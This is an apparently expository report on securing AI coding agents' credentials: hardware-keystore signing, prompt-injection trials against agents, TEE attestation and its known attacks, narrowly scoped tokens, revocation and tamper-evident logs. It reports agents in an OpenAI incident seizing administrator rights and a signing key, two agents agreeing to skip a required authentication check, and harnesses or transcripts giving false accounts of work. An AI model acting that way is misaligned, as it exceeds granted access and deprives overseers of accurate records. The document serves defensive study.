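The most important of the fixed rules uses a hash, or short fingerprint, of the document. Suppose an engineer has reviewed a patch for the billing software and wants A only to apply it. Before A starts, the company's software computes the patch's hash and registers it with the keystore. If A later requests a signature on anything else, the hashes won't match, and the keystore rejects the request within a millisecond. A can't register a hash, so a planted instruction can't make it replace the approved patch.

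This is close to Hardy's solution, because the permission applies to one particular document rather than to whatever the caller names. Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same approach for payments, fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice.

Often nobody can register a hash in advance. If the engineer asks A to find and repair a bug, the patch doesn't exist until A has written it. The prototype then holds the request until a person approves it, and refuses it if nobody responds. It also asks for approval if the agent has fetched a web page during the session, even if somebody has registered a hash. The language-model filter can be deceived, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it, because a request with no registered hash goes to a person even if it passes the filter.

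### Testing the prototype

For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio adapted attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) each worked on three signing tasks while reading material that contained a planted instruction. The instruction had one of four goals. Two involved signing a substitute document, one involved signing an extra document before starting the real task, and one involved printing the private key. They ran each combination four times with the protections and four times without, for 144 trials in each condition.

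Without the protections, 26 of the 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded. With all five layers active and the right document's hash registered in advance, none did. The 95% confidence interval for that zero success rate extends to 2.6%.

The unprotected trials also show what a keystore does by itself. In 108 of them, the attacker wanted a signature, and the agent had to use the keystore and couldn't copy the key from a file. Eighteen of these attacks succeeded anyway. In the other 36, the attacker wanted the key itself, which the agent could read from an ordinary file. Eight of those attacks succeeded, but with the keystore there was no key file to read.

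The fall to zero is unsurprising because it follows from the design. If the keystore signs only a document with a particular hash, no instruction to the model can get a different one signed. The trials check that the software works as intended, but they don't measure how hard it would be to break. The 18.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary agents, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions without refusing. They also left a fourth model out of the total because it followed the planted instruction in only one of 48 trials.

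Most of the tests also used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore and has no physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their software's standard tests on a real TPM, and the software passed. They expect the attack results to be the same on a TPM. This is reasonable for the signing attacks, because the checks run before a request reaches the device.

The protections did not interfere with honest work in this small test. With all layers active, the models completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

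The test of human approval was weaker because no person took part. The planted instruction was in a tool's description, and nobody had registered a hash. Two models signed the wrong document in 56 of 60 runs without protection, and in none with the approval rule in force. Requests for approval went unanswered until they timed out, and these counted as blocked. In the test with legitimate tasks, the software approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the prototype stops and waits, but not that a tired engineer with forty requests to review would notice the bad one. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue, and their prototype does not yet limit how many requests a person receives.

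### The cost in time

With only the fixed rules, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM. The filter added roughly a second, for totals of about 1.1 and 1.4 seconds. These delays would hardly affect a coding agent that signs a few changes an hour.

A shared TPM can become a bottleneck, however. When 20 agents used the same TPM, a signature took 31 seconds on average even without the filter, and 67 of 100 requests failed. In nearly all failures, the chip was so slow that the agent's session expired or reached its limit before the signature was ready. A company with many agents would need faster hardware or more devices. Sambrook and Sovio intend the design for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on code changes and official documents, not for every request to an online service.

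They also warn against making the agent's key available through ordinary tools. If A could run Git on a machine where Git used that key directly, the device would sign A's changes without the checks. People and agents therefore need separate keys. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, and a company could easily break it by accident while making Git more convenient for its developers.

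For A and B, the prototype also needs more work. Git can't verify its signatures yet, because the prototype signs a description of a code change (the project's files and the accompanying message) rather than the record Git creates.

### Giving a secret only to known software

A keystore can't hide the code host's token from the broker, but attestation at least lets the company give the token only to the right broker software, on a machine that protects it.

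The machine needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and memory from the rest of the machine and can attest to what was loaded. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA do this for an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. They are designed to keep out even the administrator of the physical machine. The company could run its broker in such a virtual machine on a rented server.

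When the virtual machine starts, the processor or its trusted firmware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software being loaded. Replacing even one program with an altered version would change the measurement.

A key service run by the company then sends the virtual machine a fresh random number and requests evidence. The processor signs the random number together with the measurement, using a key that software should not be able to extract. The random number shows that the evidence was not copied from an earlier, untampered start.

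A verifier checks the signature on this evidence against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the value the company calculated when it built the broker. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* calls the machine that produces the evidence the "attester" and the party that decides whether to trust that machine the "relying party". The verifier is separate from both, so the relying party doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's evidence.

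If the measurement matches, the key service releases the code host's token, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it. If someone had replaced the broker with a version that copied every token to a file, the measurement would not match and the key service would not release the token.

Secure hardware reduces SPIRE's dependence on an uncompromised kernel. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine* that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE identity while running on a machine that somebody has tampered with. A virtual machine's startup measurement normally includes its kernel, so it would reveal a kernel altered before startup, but not a later break-in.

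The TEE also doesn't separate the programs inside the virtual machine from each other, although it keeps the host out. If A's sandbox were in the same virtual machine as the broker, the TEE wouldn't keep A's code from the token, so the sandbox and the broker still have to run separately.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, combines protected keys with attestation. Ganesan modelled it on passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a key held on their phone or computer. A passkey works only for the site that created it, and the browser determines which site that is, so someone who falls for a fake banking page can't log a thief in to the real bank. But a passkey requires a human gesture at each login, so an agent working alone can't use one.

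In the design, a background program called the authenticator runs under separate privileges from the agent and holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. It has a long-lived key that identifies the authenticator, a separate key for each combination of agent and service, and a key for signing a record of each action. The person responsible for the agent has an ordinary passkey on their own device, which they use to sign a mandate setting out what the agent may do and to approve risky actions.

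For A, there would be one key for the code host and another for the package registry. A signature made with one is useless at the other service. Each signature also includes a counter that must keep rising. If a service receives a number that isn't higher than the last one, it treats the key as copied and revokes it.

The harness does the browser's job. It takes the destination's name from the open encrypted connection, and the authenticator includes that name in what it signs. The model can request an action but can't choose the name that goes into the signature. If a planted instruction sends A to an imitation of the code host, the authenticator has no key for that site, and a signature captured by the site's owner would not work at the real site. In Hardy's story, the trouble began when the compiler accepted a file name from the customer. Ganesan avoids the equivalent mistake by taking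 the destination's name from a component that the attacker's text doesn't control.

This works only if the harness controls the agent's network connections. Otherwise, A's Git program could open its own connection. A could also still misuse a service that it has permission to contact, as it could when a broker restricts it to a list of permitted hosts.

A service may need to know how well an agent's key is protected, but every chip maker has its own form of evidence. Ganesan's design translates the evidence into four assurance levels:

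| Level | Protection of the agent's key | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | A key in a file |
| AL1 | The platform's key store, without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | A program that a cloud provider vouches for |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, but the machine's other software is not isolated | A TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measurement of the harness | A virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |

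The company could then write one rule for all its machines, such as requiring AL2 and human approval to publish a package. Ganesan expects that developers' laptops will typically reach AL2 and protected cloud machines AL3. If an agent's session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and the old key stays in the laptop.

Many services still accept only ordinary bearer tokens. The authenticator can get one through a broker, but it records the action at AL1 or lower, even if the agent runs in a TEE. That seems right, because anyone who steals a bearer token can use it without the hardware.

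The levels rate how well an agent's key is protected, not how the agent behaves, so a company that relaxed its other checks for AL3 agents would be misreading the scale.

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and expects that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. He describes these as judgments rather than measurements. The design has not been fully implemented, so there are no figures for its speed or reliability, and nobody has tested whether people would read the approval requests carefully. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype is more limited but provides some evidence on performance. Its results with a shared TPM suggest that a design that needs a hardware signature for each login could run into trouble on a busy machine.

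### What was loaded and what it will do

A verifier who knows exactly which code a conventional program is running can predict much of what it will do. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that if the code is fixed and always follows the same path, attesting to the software amounts to attesting to its behaviour. This isn't true of an agent, because its next step depends on what the model reads. A verifier could confirm every file in A's harness and still have no evidence about whether A would obey an instruction in the next bug report.

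Evidence about the model itself is also harder to get. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, a research design by Bodea and colleagues that extends the protected area from the main processor to the graphics processor, where models usually run. The design can protect the model's inputs, outputs and weights (the numbers that training produces). A's model runs on another company's machines, so that company would have to supply the evidence. The evidence would be useful for showing that nobody had secretly swapped the model, but it wouldn't show that a patch was safe, because the same weights can produce a good patch from one input and a harmful one from another.

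Agents also load new code as they work, so the initial measurement does not cover a package that A installs an hour after the start. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing an agent's tools at the start of each session and including them in the measurement, so that a service could verify the complete set. They describe this idea as speculative, and it would suit an agent with ten fixed tools much better than a coding agent whose job includes writing programs. They also warn that tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, for example if one reads private files and another sends messages.

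An ordinary program with a fixed rule should decide whether to accept the evidence, because a model might agree to skip the check. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were told to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, although their policy required it.

A client may correctly verify genuine software on one machine but send its data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found this flaw in the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. They tested seven methods for tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented it. The flaw affected real products, including the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in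 WhatsApp. For the company with A and B, the key service might approve the real broker but send the token to an impostor.

### Administrators and physical attacks

The designs for agents aren't meant to withstand someone who controls the machine's operating system. Ganesan excludes administrators of a developer's laptop from his threat model, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised kernel. Such an attacker still couldn't read the key out of a secure chip that works properly, but could probably imitate the program that is allowed to use the key. Both threat models also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

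TEEs are meant to go further by protecting a virtual machine from whoever runs the server, but research from 2025 and 2026 shows that current products don't fully do this. In 2025, several teams extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's TEEs after physically installing a device in the server. According to SecurityWeek, one of the attacks, TEE.fail, worked on the latest products from both makers and undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with brief physical access and control of the host's software can interfere with virtual machines protected by either maker's TEE and forge Intel's attestation.

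Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not meant to prevent such attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that customers buy this technology to protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. The makers were open about the limit, but the researchers have the better argument about what customers need. If a TEE depends on the provider's staff behaving well, its customers are much less independent of the provider than the usual description suggests.

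A lasting fix would require new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the 2025 attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which software updates can't change. It also notes that servers in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. A company could therefore require both the processor's attestation and the cloud provider's confirmation that the machine is one of its own before releasing a secret. SPIRE already obtains this confirmation on AWS.

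Physical attacks are a minor concern for a company that only wants to supervise A, since a coding agent can't physically tamper with the hardware. They matter more to a customer or a court that has to trust records produced on the company's own machines.

Attacks that need only software are more relevant to agents. *Mior* (2026) shows that someone who controls the host of an AMD-protected virtual machine can read and change its memory and forge its attestation without touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, which extracts the root secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD server processors. Someone with such a secret could forge convincing evidence for software that never ran on a genuine protected machine, and a key service that trusted the evidence would release its keys.

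An agent in a working sandbox doesn't control the host, so it couldn't begin either attack. But the agents in the OpenAI incident gained administrator rights on a service outside their sandboxes, and a company shouldn't assume its own agents will never reach a host. The TEE is best used as a further barrier behind the sandbox. The company should also be ready to replace any key it has released if the processor's maker announces a new flaw.

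## How narrow and short-lived should an agent's credentials be?

Sandboxes, brokers and security chips can all fail. Even when they work, an agent can misuse a credential by making requests that the broker permits. In both cases, the damage depends on the credential's scope, meaning the services, actions, resources and times for which it is valid. Ideally, a credential would cover only one agent's current task and stop working when the task ends. The main difficulties are working out what the task needs and getting services to enforce the limits.

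### What to limit

Suppose an engineer, Maria, asks agent A to fix a rounding error in the billing software. The agent has to read the billing repository, push a change to it and download some packages. The company can limit the agent's credential by service (the code host but not payroll), by action (pushing but not deleting), by resource (billing but not the website) and by time (this afternoon). It can also make the credential valid only for agent A.

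Limiting a credential's scope and limiting its lifetime prevent different harms. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. A shorter lifetime would not have helped, because the agent was using the token legitimately at the time. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have used it to read the private ones.

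A credential that covers several things at once can easily permit more than anyone intended. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, a request that lists several services and several permissions counts as a request for every permission at every service. An agent that needs to write to the code host but only read from the package registry could use a separate token for each, because a single token with both permissions might also let it publish packages.

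The company can also keep some limits outside the credential. In Red Hat's demonstration, a newly deployed agent has no permissions, whatever its name suggests, until someone adds a rule for it to the policy service. An administrator can later narrow the agent's access by editing that rule, without changing the agent.

### One credential for each agent and task

Giving each agent its own credential limits damage and makes actions easier to trace. If two agents share a credential, as many workloads did at OpenAI, it has to permit everything either agent needs, and overseers can't tell from the log which one acted. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential with an explicit expiry time. They call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they are usually long-lived, are hard to replace and don't show who is using them.

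The company can go further and give A a separate credential for each task. Then, if a planted instruction corrupts A's work on one bug report, the company can cancel that task's credential while A's other work continues. The log also records which task each push belonged to. Ganesan's design uses per-task credentials for agents in the cloud. Its credentials can last longer on a developer's machine, until the developer's authorization expires or someone revokes it.

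According to IDPro, most agents run for only seconds or minutes, though some run for hours or days. Frequently replaced credentials therefore suit them better than a 90-day token, which would still be valid after nearly every agent that used it had stopped running.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the company has 40 repositories and gives A a token that covers all of them for 90 days. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of exposure:

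40 repositories × 90 days = 3,600 repository-days

A token for the billing repository alone, valid for one hour, gives:

1 repository × 1/24 day = 1/24 repository-day

The narrow token's exposure is 86,400 times smaller because it covers 40 times fewer repositories and its lifetime is 2,160 times shorter.

The larger factor, which comes from the shorter lifetime, is less reliable because a fast agent may do its harm before even a one-hour token expires. In the OpenAI incident, agents that had gained administrator rights created two new accounts within half an hour. If A needs only five minutes to push a harmful change, a one-hour token is no safer than a 90-day one, and the only improvement is the factor of 40 from limiting which repositories the token can reach. If billing was the only repository worth attacking, that limit doesn't help either.

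A short lifetime helps most when someone finds a token later, in an old log or a public file. Truffle Security found leaked credentials that still worked after more than two years in public, and a one-hour token would have expired long before then. But this benefit disappears if A's code can renew the token.

The calculation also ignores what the token permits. Reading a repository for an hour and deleting it count the same.

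### Tokens that work only with a key

Anyone who copies a short-lived bearer token can use it until it expires. A sender-constrained token also requires the sender to prove that it has a particular private key. Two internet standards describe how to add this requirement to OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put the proof in each request. Suppose a proxy outside A's sandbox holds the private key:

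1. The proxy asks the company's token service for an access token. It attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key.
2. The token service checks the signature and issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the matching public key.
3. When A wants to push, the proxy sends the guard the token and a new proof. The new proof covers the type of request, its address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
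4. The guard checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the other details match the request. If anything is wrong, it refuses.

Someone who finds only the token can't produce the proof. A copied proof isn't much use either, because the guard should accept it only for seconds or minutes and can reject a proof whose number has already been used. The proof doesn't cover the content of the push, so the encrypted connection still has to protect the content from tampering.

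*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties each token to the certificate that the proxy already presents when it connects. The token service puts a hash of this certificate in the token, and the guard rejects a request if the hash does not match the certificate on the current connection. The proxy does not need to prove separately that it holds the private key, because setting up the connection already proves it.

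A token bound to the proxy's certificate stops working when that certificate changes. SPIRE normally replaces certificates about every 30 minutes, so the proxy would need a new token just as often. Certificate-bound tokens are also harder to use when another proxy ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the guard, because the standard doesn't specify how to pass on the certificate's details. DPoP is easier to use in that case because its proof travels in the request itself.

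Both methods work only if the service does the check. Fett and colleagues say that a service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token.

Tokens bound to a key also depend on keeping that key away from the agent. If the token and key are both in the agent's sandbox, the agent can copy both, and binding the token to the key achieves nothing. A security chip prevents the agent from copying the key, but Fett and colleagues warn that untrusted code running in the client can still have new proofs signed while the client is online, and can use them from another machine. It might also have proofs signed with future dates and copy them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

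If a separate proxy holds the key, A's code can't sign proofs of its own choosing, although it can still ask the proxy to make a permitted request. The proxy could keep an ordinary bearer token out of the sandbox just as well, but it has to send the token to every service it calls. If one of those services is compromised or logs the token, the constraint stops anyone from using the token elsewhere.

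### Acting for someone or as someone

A credential can also show whom the agent is acting for. Jones and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. With impersonation, A receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from Maria to the services it calls. With delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token shows that A is acting for Maria.

To get a delegation token, A's proxy sends the token service one token that identifies Maria and another that identifies A. The service checks both tokens and, if A may act for Maria, issues a new token that names them both. Maria's original token can list who may act for her. The service should also authenticate the proxy, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

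Decoded, an illustrative token for A might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "guard",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A/task-17" },
  "scope": "billing:push",
  "exp": 1796482800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the key in A's proxy" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field names Maria, and "act" (actor) names the agent working for her. The token is for the guard, permits pushes to billing, and expires at 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The last field ties it to the proxy's key. After a push, the guard's log could say:

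`14:12 agent-A/task-17, for maria: push to billing, allowed`

With impersonation, the token would have no "act" field, and the entry would be:

`14:12 maria: push to billing, allowed`

Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, a post on a security blog, describes an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because it followed instructions on a web page. Under impersonation, the logs show an employee making a permitted export, and the company can't cut off the agent without cutting off the employee. Under delegation, the company can revoke the agent's identity alone. An agent that is given a person's own token has all of that person's permissions. Darinor says this is true of every impersonating agent, but Jones and colleagues note that a token service can limit an impersonation token in scope or time, or to a single use. The main advantage of delegation is that the logs accurately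 show who acted.

Even an accurate entry doesn't prove that Maria wanted the push, only that A was authorized to act for her.

Implementations also differ in which name they put in which field. Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in the subject field and the user, Alice, in the actor field, the reverse of the examples in the standard. Software that followed the standard would take Red Hat's token to mean that Alice was acting for the agent. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes common rules under which the subject is always the party who gave the authorization and the actor is whoever is using it. This is an individual's draft, so for now a company has to check that its token service, its guard and its log all use the same convention.

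Longer chains are less reliable. If A passes part of its task to another agent, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor and list A as an earlier one. But under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat the earlier names as information. Darinor describes a weakness, disclosed in February 2026, that lets a compromised service in the chain combine tokens from two unrelated tasks into a correctly signed token for a delegation that never happened. A draft remedy would add a signed receipt at each step, linked to the person's original consent.

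### Mandates that can only narrow

In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a person signs a mandate that sets the agent's limits. For the billing fix, the authenticator would create a key for A and show Maria a draft of the mandate in plain language, perhaps on her phone. The mandate might let A read and push to billing until 6 p.m. but require a new approval from Maria before A publishes a package. It also identifies A's key, sets a minimum level of protection for that key, and states whether A may delegate any of its work.

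The authenticator checks the mandate before it signs a request, and the service checks it again before issuing a short-lived token tied to A's key. A planted instruction can make A ask for access to the website, but A can't change what Maria signed. If an action needs new approval, Maria's signature covers only that exact action, so A can't reuse the signature for another.

When A hands work to a helper agent, the helper gets its own mandate, which must fit inside A's. It can't add a service or an action, last longer, or accept a weaker level of key protection. A could give a test-running helper read access to billing until 4 p.m., but not access to the website or permission to work until midnight. The same rule applies if the helper passes on part of its work, so permissions can't grow along the chain. With ordinary token exchange, the token service decides how much to grant at each step,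 and the standard only suggests limiting scope and lifetime.

Ganesan expects that a mandate naming particular repositories would have contained the GitHub incident. That seems right if the task involved only the public repository. But if an agent needs to read private code and write public comments, its mandate has to permit both, so it won't stop the agent from copying private code into a comment.

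The mandate is also only as narrow as the person makes it. Maria may not know in advance which repositories the fix will touch, and after a few interruptions she might sign a mandate that covers all 40.

### Cancelling a credential

If A starts misbehaving at 14:10 with a token that expires at 15:00, the company will want to cancel the token immediately. Whether it can depends on how services check tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) contrasts two designs. In one, the token is only a reference number that the service checks with the issuer on every request, so the issuer can cancel it at once. In the other, the token contains the necessary information and a signature, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. This is faster and keeps working if the issuer is down, but a service that isn't notified of a cancellation will keep accepting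 the token until it expires.

The company could send its services a list of cancelled tokens. According to the developer guide *Revoking Access*, a company without such a list can only block renewal and wait for existing tokens to expire, which is the main reason to make self-contained tokens extremely short-lived. With one-hour tokens, A could keep working for almost an hour after the company decided to stop it. Five-minute tokens would cut that to at most five minutes, but each agent would have to renew twelve times an hour, and a failure of the token service would soon stop every agent.

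Kasselman and colleagues regard short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. For agents that act quickly, it would be better to have both. Expiry disables tokens that everyone has forgotten, but an agent can do harm before its token expires, so a guard should also be able to refuse the agent's next request.

Cancelling one token may leave others working. Many systems issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that cancelling a refresh token does not immediately stop access tokens already issued if the issuer can't revoke them. Token exchange has the same problem, because the standard creates no lasting link between the original token and the new one. If A exchanged its token for three others, the company may have to find and cancel all three. Under the draft with signed receipts, cancelling a token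 would also cancel everything derived from it.

Ganesan's design revokes an agent's credential when its mandate expires, when an administrator intervenes, when the machine fails a new attestation check, or when the record of the agent's actions has a break in it. If the company's login system revokes the agent's access, the authenticator destroys the corresponding keys.

These measures are not enough after someone steals the key that signs the tokens, as the agents at OpenAI did. The issuer can't add a forged token it has never seen to a list of cancelled tokens. Tying tokens to a sender's key doesn't help either, because the thief can write the fingerprint of their own key into the forged token.

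If a signing key is stolen, the company has to make its services stop trusting it. In Red Hat's demonstration, services check signatures against a list of public keys that the login system publishes. In a planned replacement, a company can add the new key to the list, start signing with it, and remove the old key after the last old token expires. After a theft, it has to remove the old key at once, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with it. Every agent then needs a new token, and any service still using a saved copy of the old list will keep accepting forgeries. Short lifetimes make this less disruptive, because agents that already renew their tokens every few minutes can recover quickly.

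Reference-number tokens avoid this risk. A service that checks each token with the issuer would reject an invented number, since the issuer has no record of it. But an attacker who controlled the issuer could add records, so the issuer still needs strong protection.

### Does narrow scoping underestimate the model?

Anthropic calls narrow scoping an obvious precaution but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", which may stop being true as Claude becomes more capable. As an example of an outdated assumption, Anthropic describes a workaround elsewhere in its software. Engineers added it because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 turned out not to need it. An outdated security assumption could do more harm than an unnecessary workaround, because it could leave a company exposed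 without its knowing. Anthropic therefore kept tokens out of the sandbox altogether.

The objection is strongest where a permitted action can lead to others. An agent whose token only allows pushes to billing might still be able to start an automatic build on a machine with more powerful credentials. At OpenAI, agents became administrators by combining a credential meant for installing software with a flaw in the package service. A capable agent may therefore be able to do more with a token than its written scope suggests.

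Still, scoping doesn't depend entirely on the model's limitations. If the code host works correctly, it will reject a push to the website made with a billing token, however clever the model is. Keeping tokens out of the sandbox also rests on assumptions, including that the agent can't escape or break into the broker. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the token's scope determines how much the company loses. Ganesan similarly argues that planted instructions can still make an agent misuse the services its mandate permits, but only within the mandate's limits. Anthropic's service follows this approach to some extent, since it uses each repository's own access token for Git.

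The two measures protect against different failures. If the company puts a token for all 40 repositories behind a broker that checks only the destination host, A can still push to any of them, even though it can't steal the token. A one-hour billing token in A's sandbox can't be used to push to the other 39, but A can copy it. Putting the one-hour billing token behind the broker prevents both problems and takes little more work than either measure alone. The remaining risk is what A pushes to billing.

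## How can the record of an agent's actions be kept out of its reach?

If A pushes a harmful change to billing, the company will check its records to find out what happened. Several programs may have recorded the push, each capturing a different part of it.

### Who writes the record

Suppose A fixes a bug and pushes the change at 14:12. Four parties could report this:

| Writer | What it can observe | What it can miss |
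|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own plans and actions, including work inside the sandbox | Anything the model or one of its scripts leaves out or invents |
| Harness | Messages to and from the model, tool calls, and the results that come back | What a command did beyond the output it returned |
| Guard or broker | Each request that passes through it, the credential used, and its own decision | Work inside the sandbox, and requests that take another route |
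| Code host | The requests it received and their effects | Requests the guard refused, and which agent acted if all of them use the company's account |

The agent's account of its actions is the most complete, but it is only as reliable as the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server that issues permissions had no record of granting permission. The agent's entry shows only that its interface logged a confirmation, and the firm's policy requires permission from the server, so this email alone disproves the claim.

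The harness writes most records of an agent's actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16.

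A harness can produce a misleading record without anyone tampering with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps in their records for this or a similar reason, although each record looked complete.

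Reading records more carefully does little to reveal whether they have been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, mixed them with the originals, and gave them to three language models. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. With three human readers per record, a majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

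Transcripts were also the main evidence about the OpenAI incident. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false parts, all of them small. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI kept separate logs for its graders and monitors, but they are hard to reconcile if those logs were the transcripts METR received. OpenAI supplied the transcripts but doesn't say whether they were the logs it meant. METR had not seen OpenAI's report and was not asked to check its claims, but it guesses that if OpenAI had used a model to score the agents' methods, that model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

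### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues added a second record, which they call a ledger. A process outside the harness's control logs every message between the harness and the model, every program that starts, and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the ledger suggests an omission, and one found only in the harness's record suggests an invention or a change.

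In their cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It did report SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps. On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. However, with only the exceptions named in advance, it would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The researchers cut this to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records, so that false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the method would do on new data.

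The ledger needs to cover both the model's messages and the programs that run. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger's copy of the messages then contained the same false results. But the ledger also held each program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and these codes revealed the false reports in all 11 runs that had a failed result.

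The company with A and B already has a second record of pushes, because the guard logs every request it handles. The company can compare this log with the harness's transcripts and investigate any push that appears in only one of them. The guard's log doesn't record changes that A makes to files inside the sandbox, so the company would need a separate monitor for those.

The guard's entries for refused requests are also useful, because they can give the company an early warning. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* records only the actions it allows, so if A tried to push to the website 20 times and failed, its log would show none of the attempts.

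Each entry also needs enough detail to settle a dispute. Zhao points out that the IETF's draft on agent identity requires a log to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. If an entry for A contained only the word "push", an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the guard was right to allow the action. The guard should also record the repository and a hash of the change. An investigator could then use the hash to check whether a harmful change was the one A pushed.

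### Where the log-signing key belongs

The log-signing key is useful only if the agent can't run code in the guard, the component that holds the key. Code running there could read the key from memory. If a security chip held the key instead, the code could still change an entry just before the chip signed it. At OpenAI, agents took the package service's signing key once they could run their own code in that service.

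Like any broker, the guard is a likely target. The company can limit the damage from a break-in by moving the log to a separate service that accepts new entries from the guard but refuses changes to old ones. This service would hold the signing key and have no connection to the sandboxes. Someone who took over the guard could then submit false entries but could not change those already in the log.

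Dai and colleagues used a similar separation for their ledger. The two programs that wrote it had different database accounts, and each agent's environment could connect to the outside only through the proxy that logged its traffic. No connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

The guard should also fill in the log entries itself, taking the time, session and repository from the request it has just handled rather than relying on A to report them. If A gives a reason for the push, the log can include it but should label it as A's statement. Otherwise, the guard's signature would make A's claim look like something the guard had observed.

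### Linking entries with a hash chain

If the guard signs each entry separately, an auditor can detect a forged entry but not a deleted one, because the remaining signatures are still valid. A hash chain links the entries together. For each entry, the log service computes a value from the entry and the previous value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function, so h(i) changes completely if any of the data changes. The starting value, h(0), is fixed. Suppose the log has four entries, and someone later rewrites entry 2 as "A: push to billing, allowed" to hide A's attempt to push to the website. The values below are invented and shortened.

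| i | Original entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05 A: read billing, allowed | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:09 A: push to website, refused | a94b | 30d8 |
| 3 | 14:12 A: push to billing, allowed | e2f0 | 91ac |
| 4 | 14:20 B: push to website, allowed | 5d37 | c66e |

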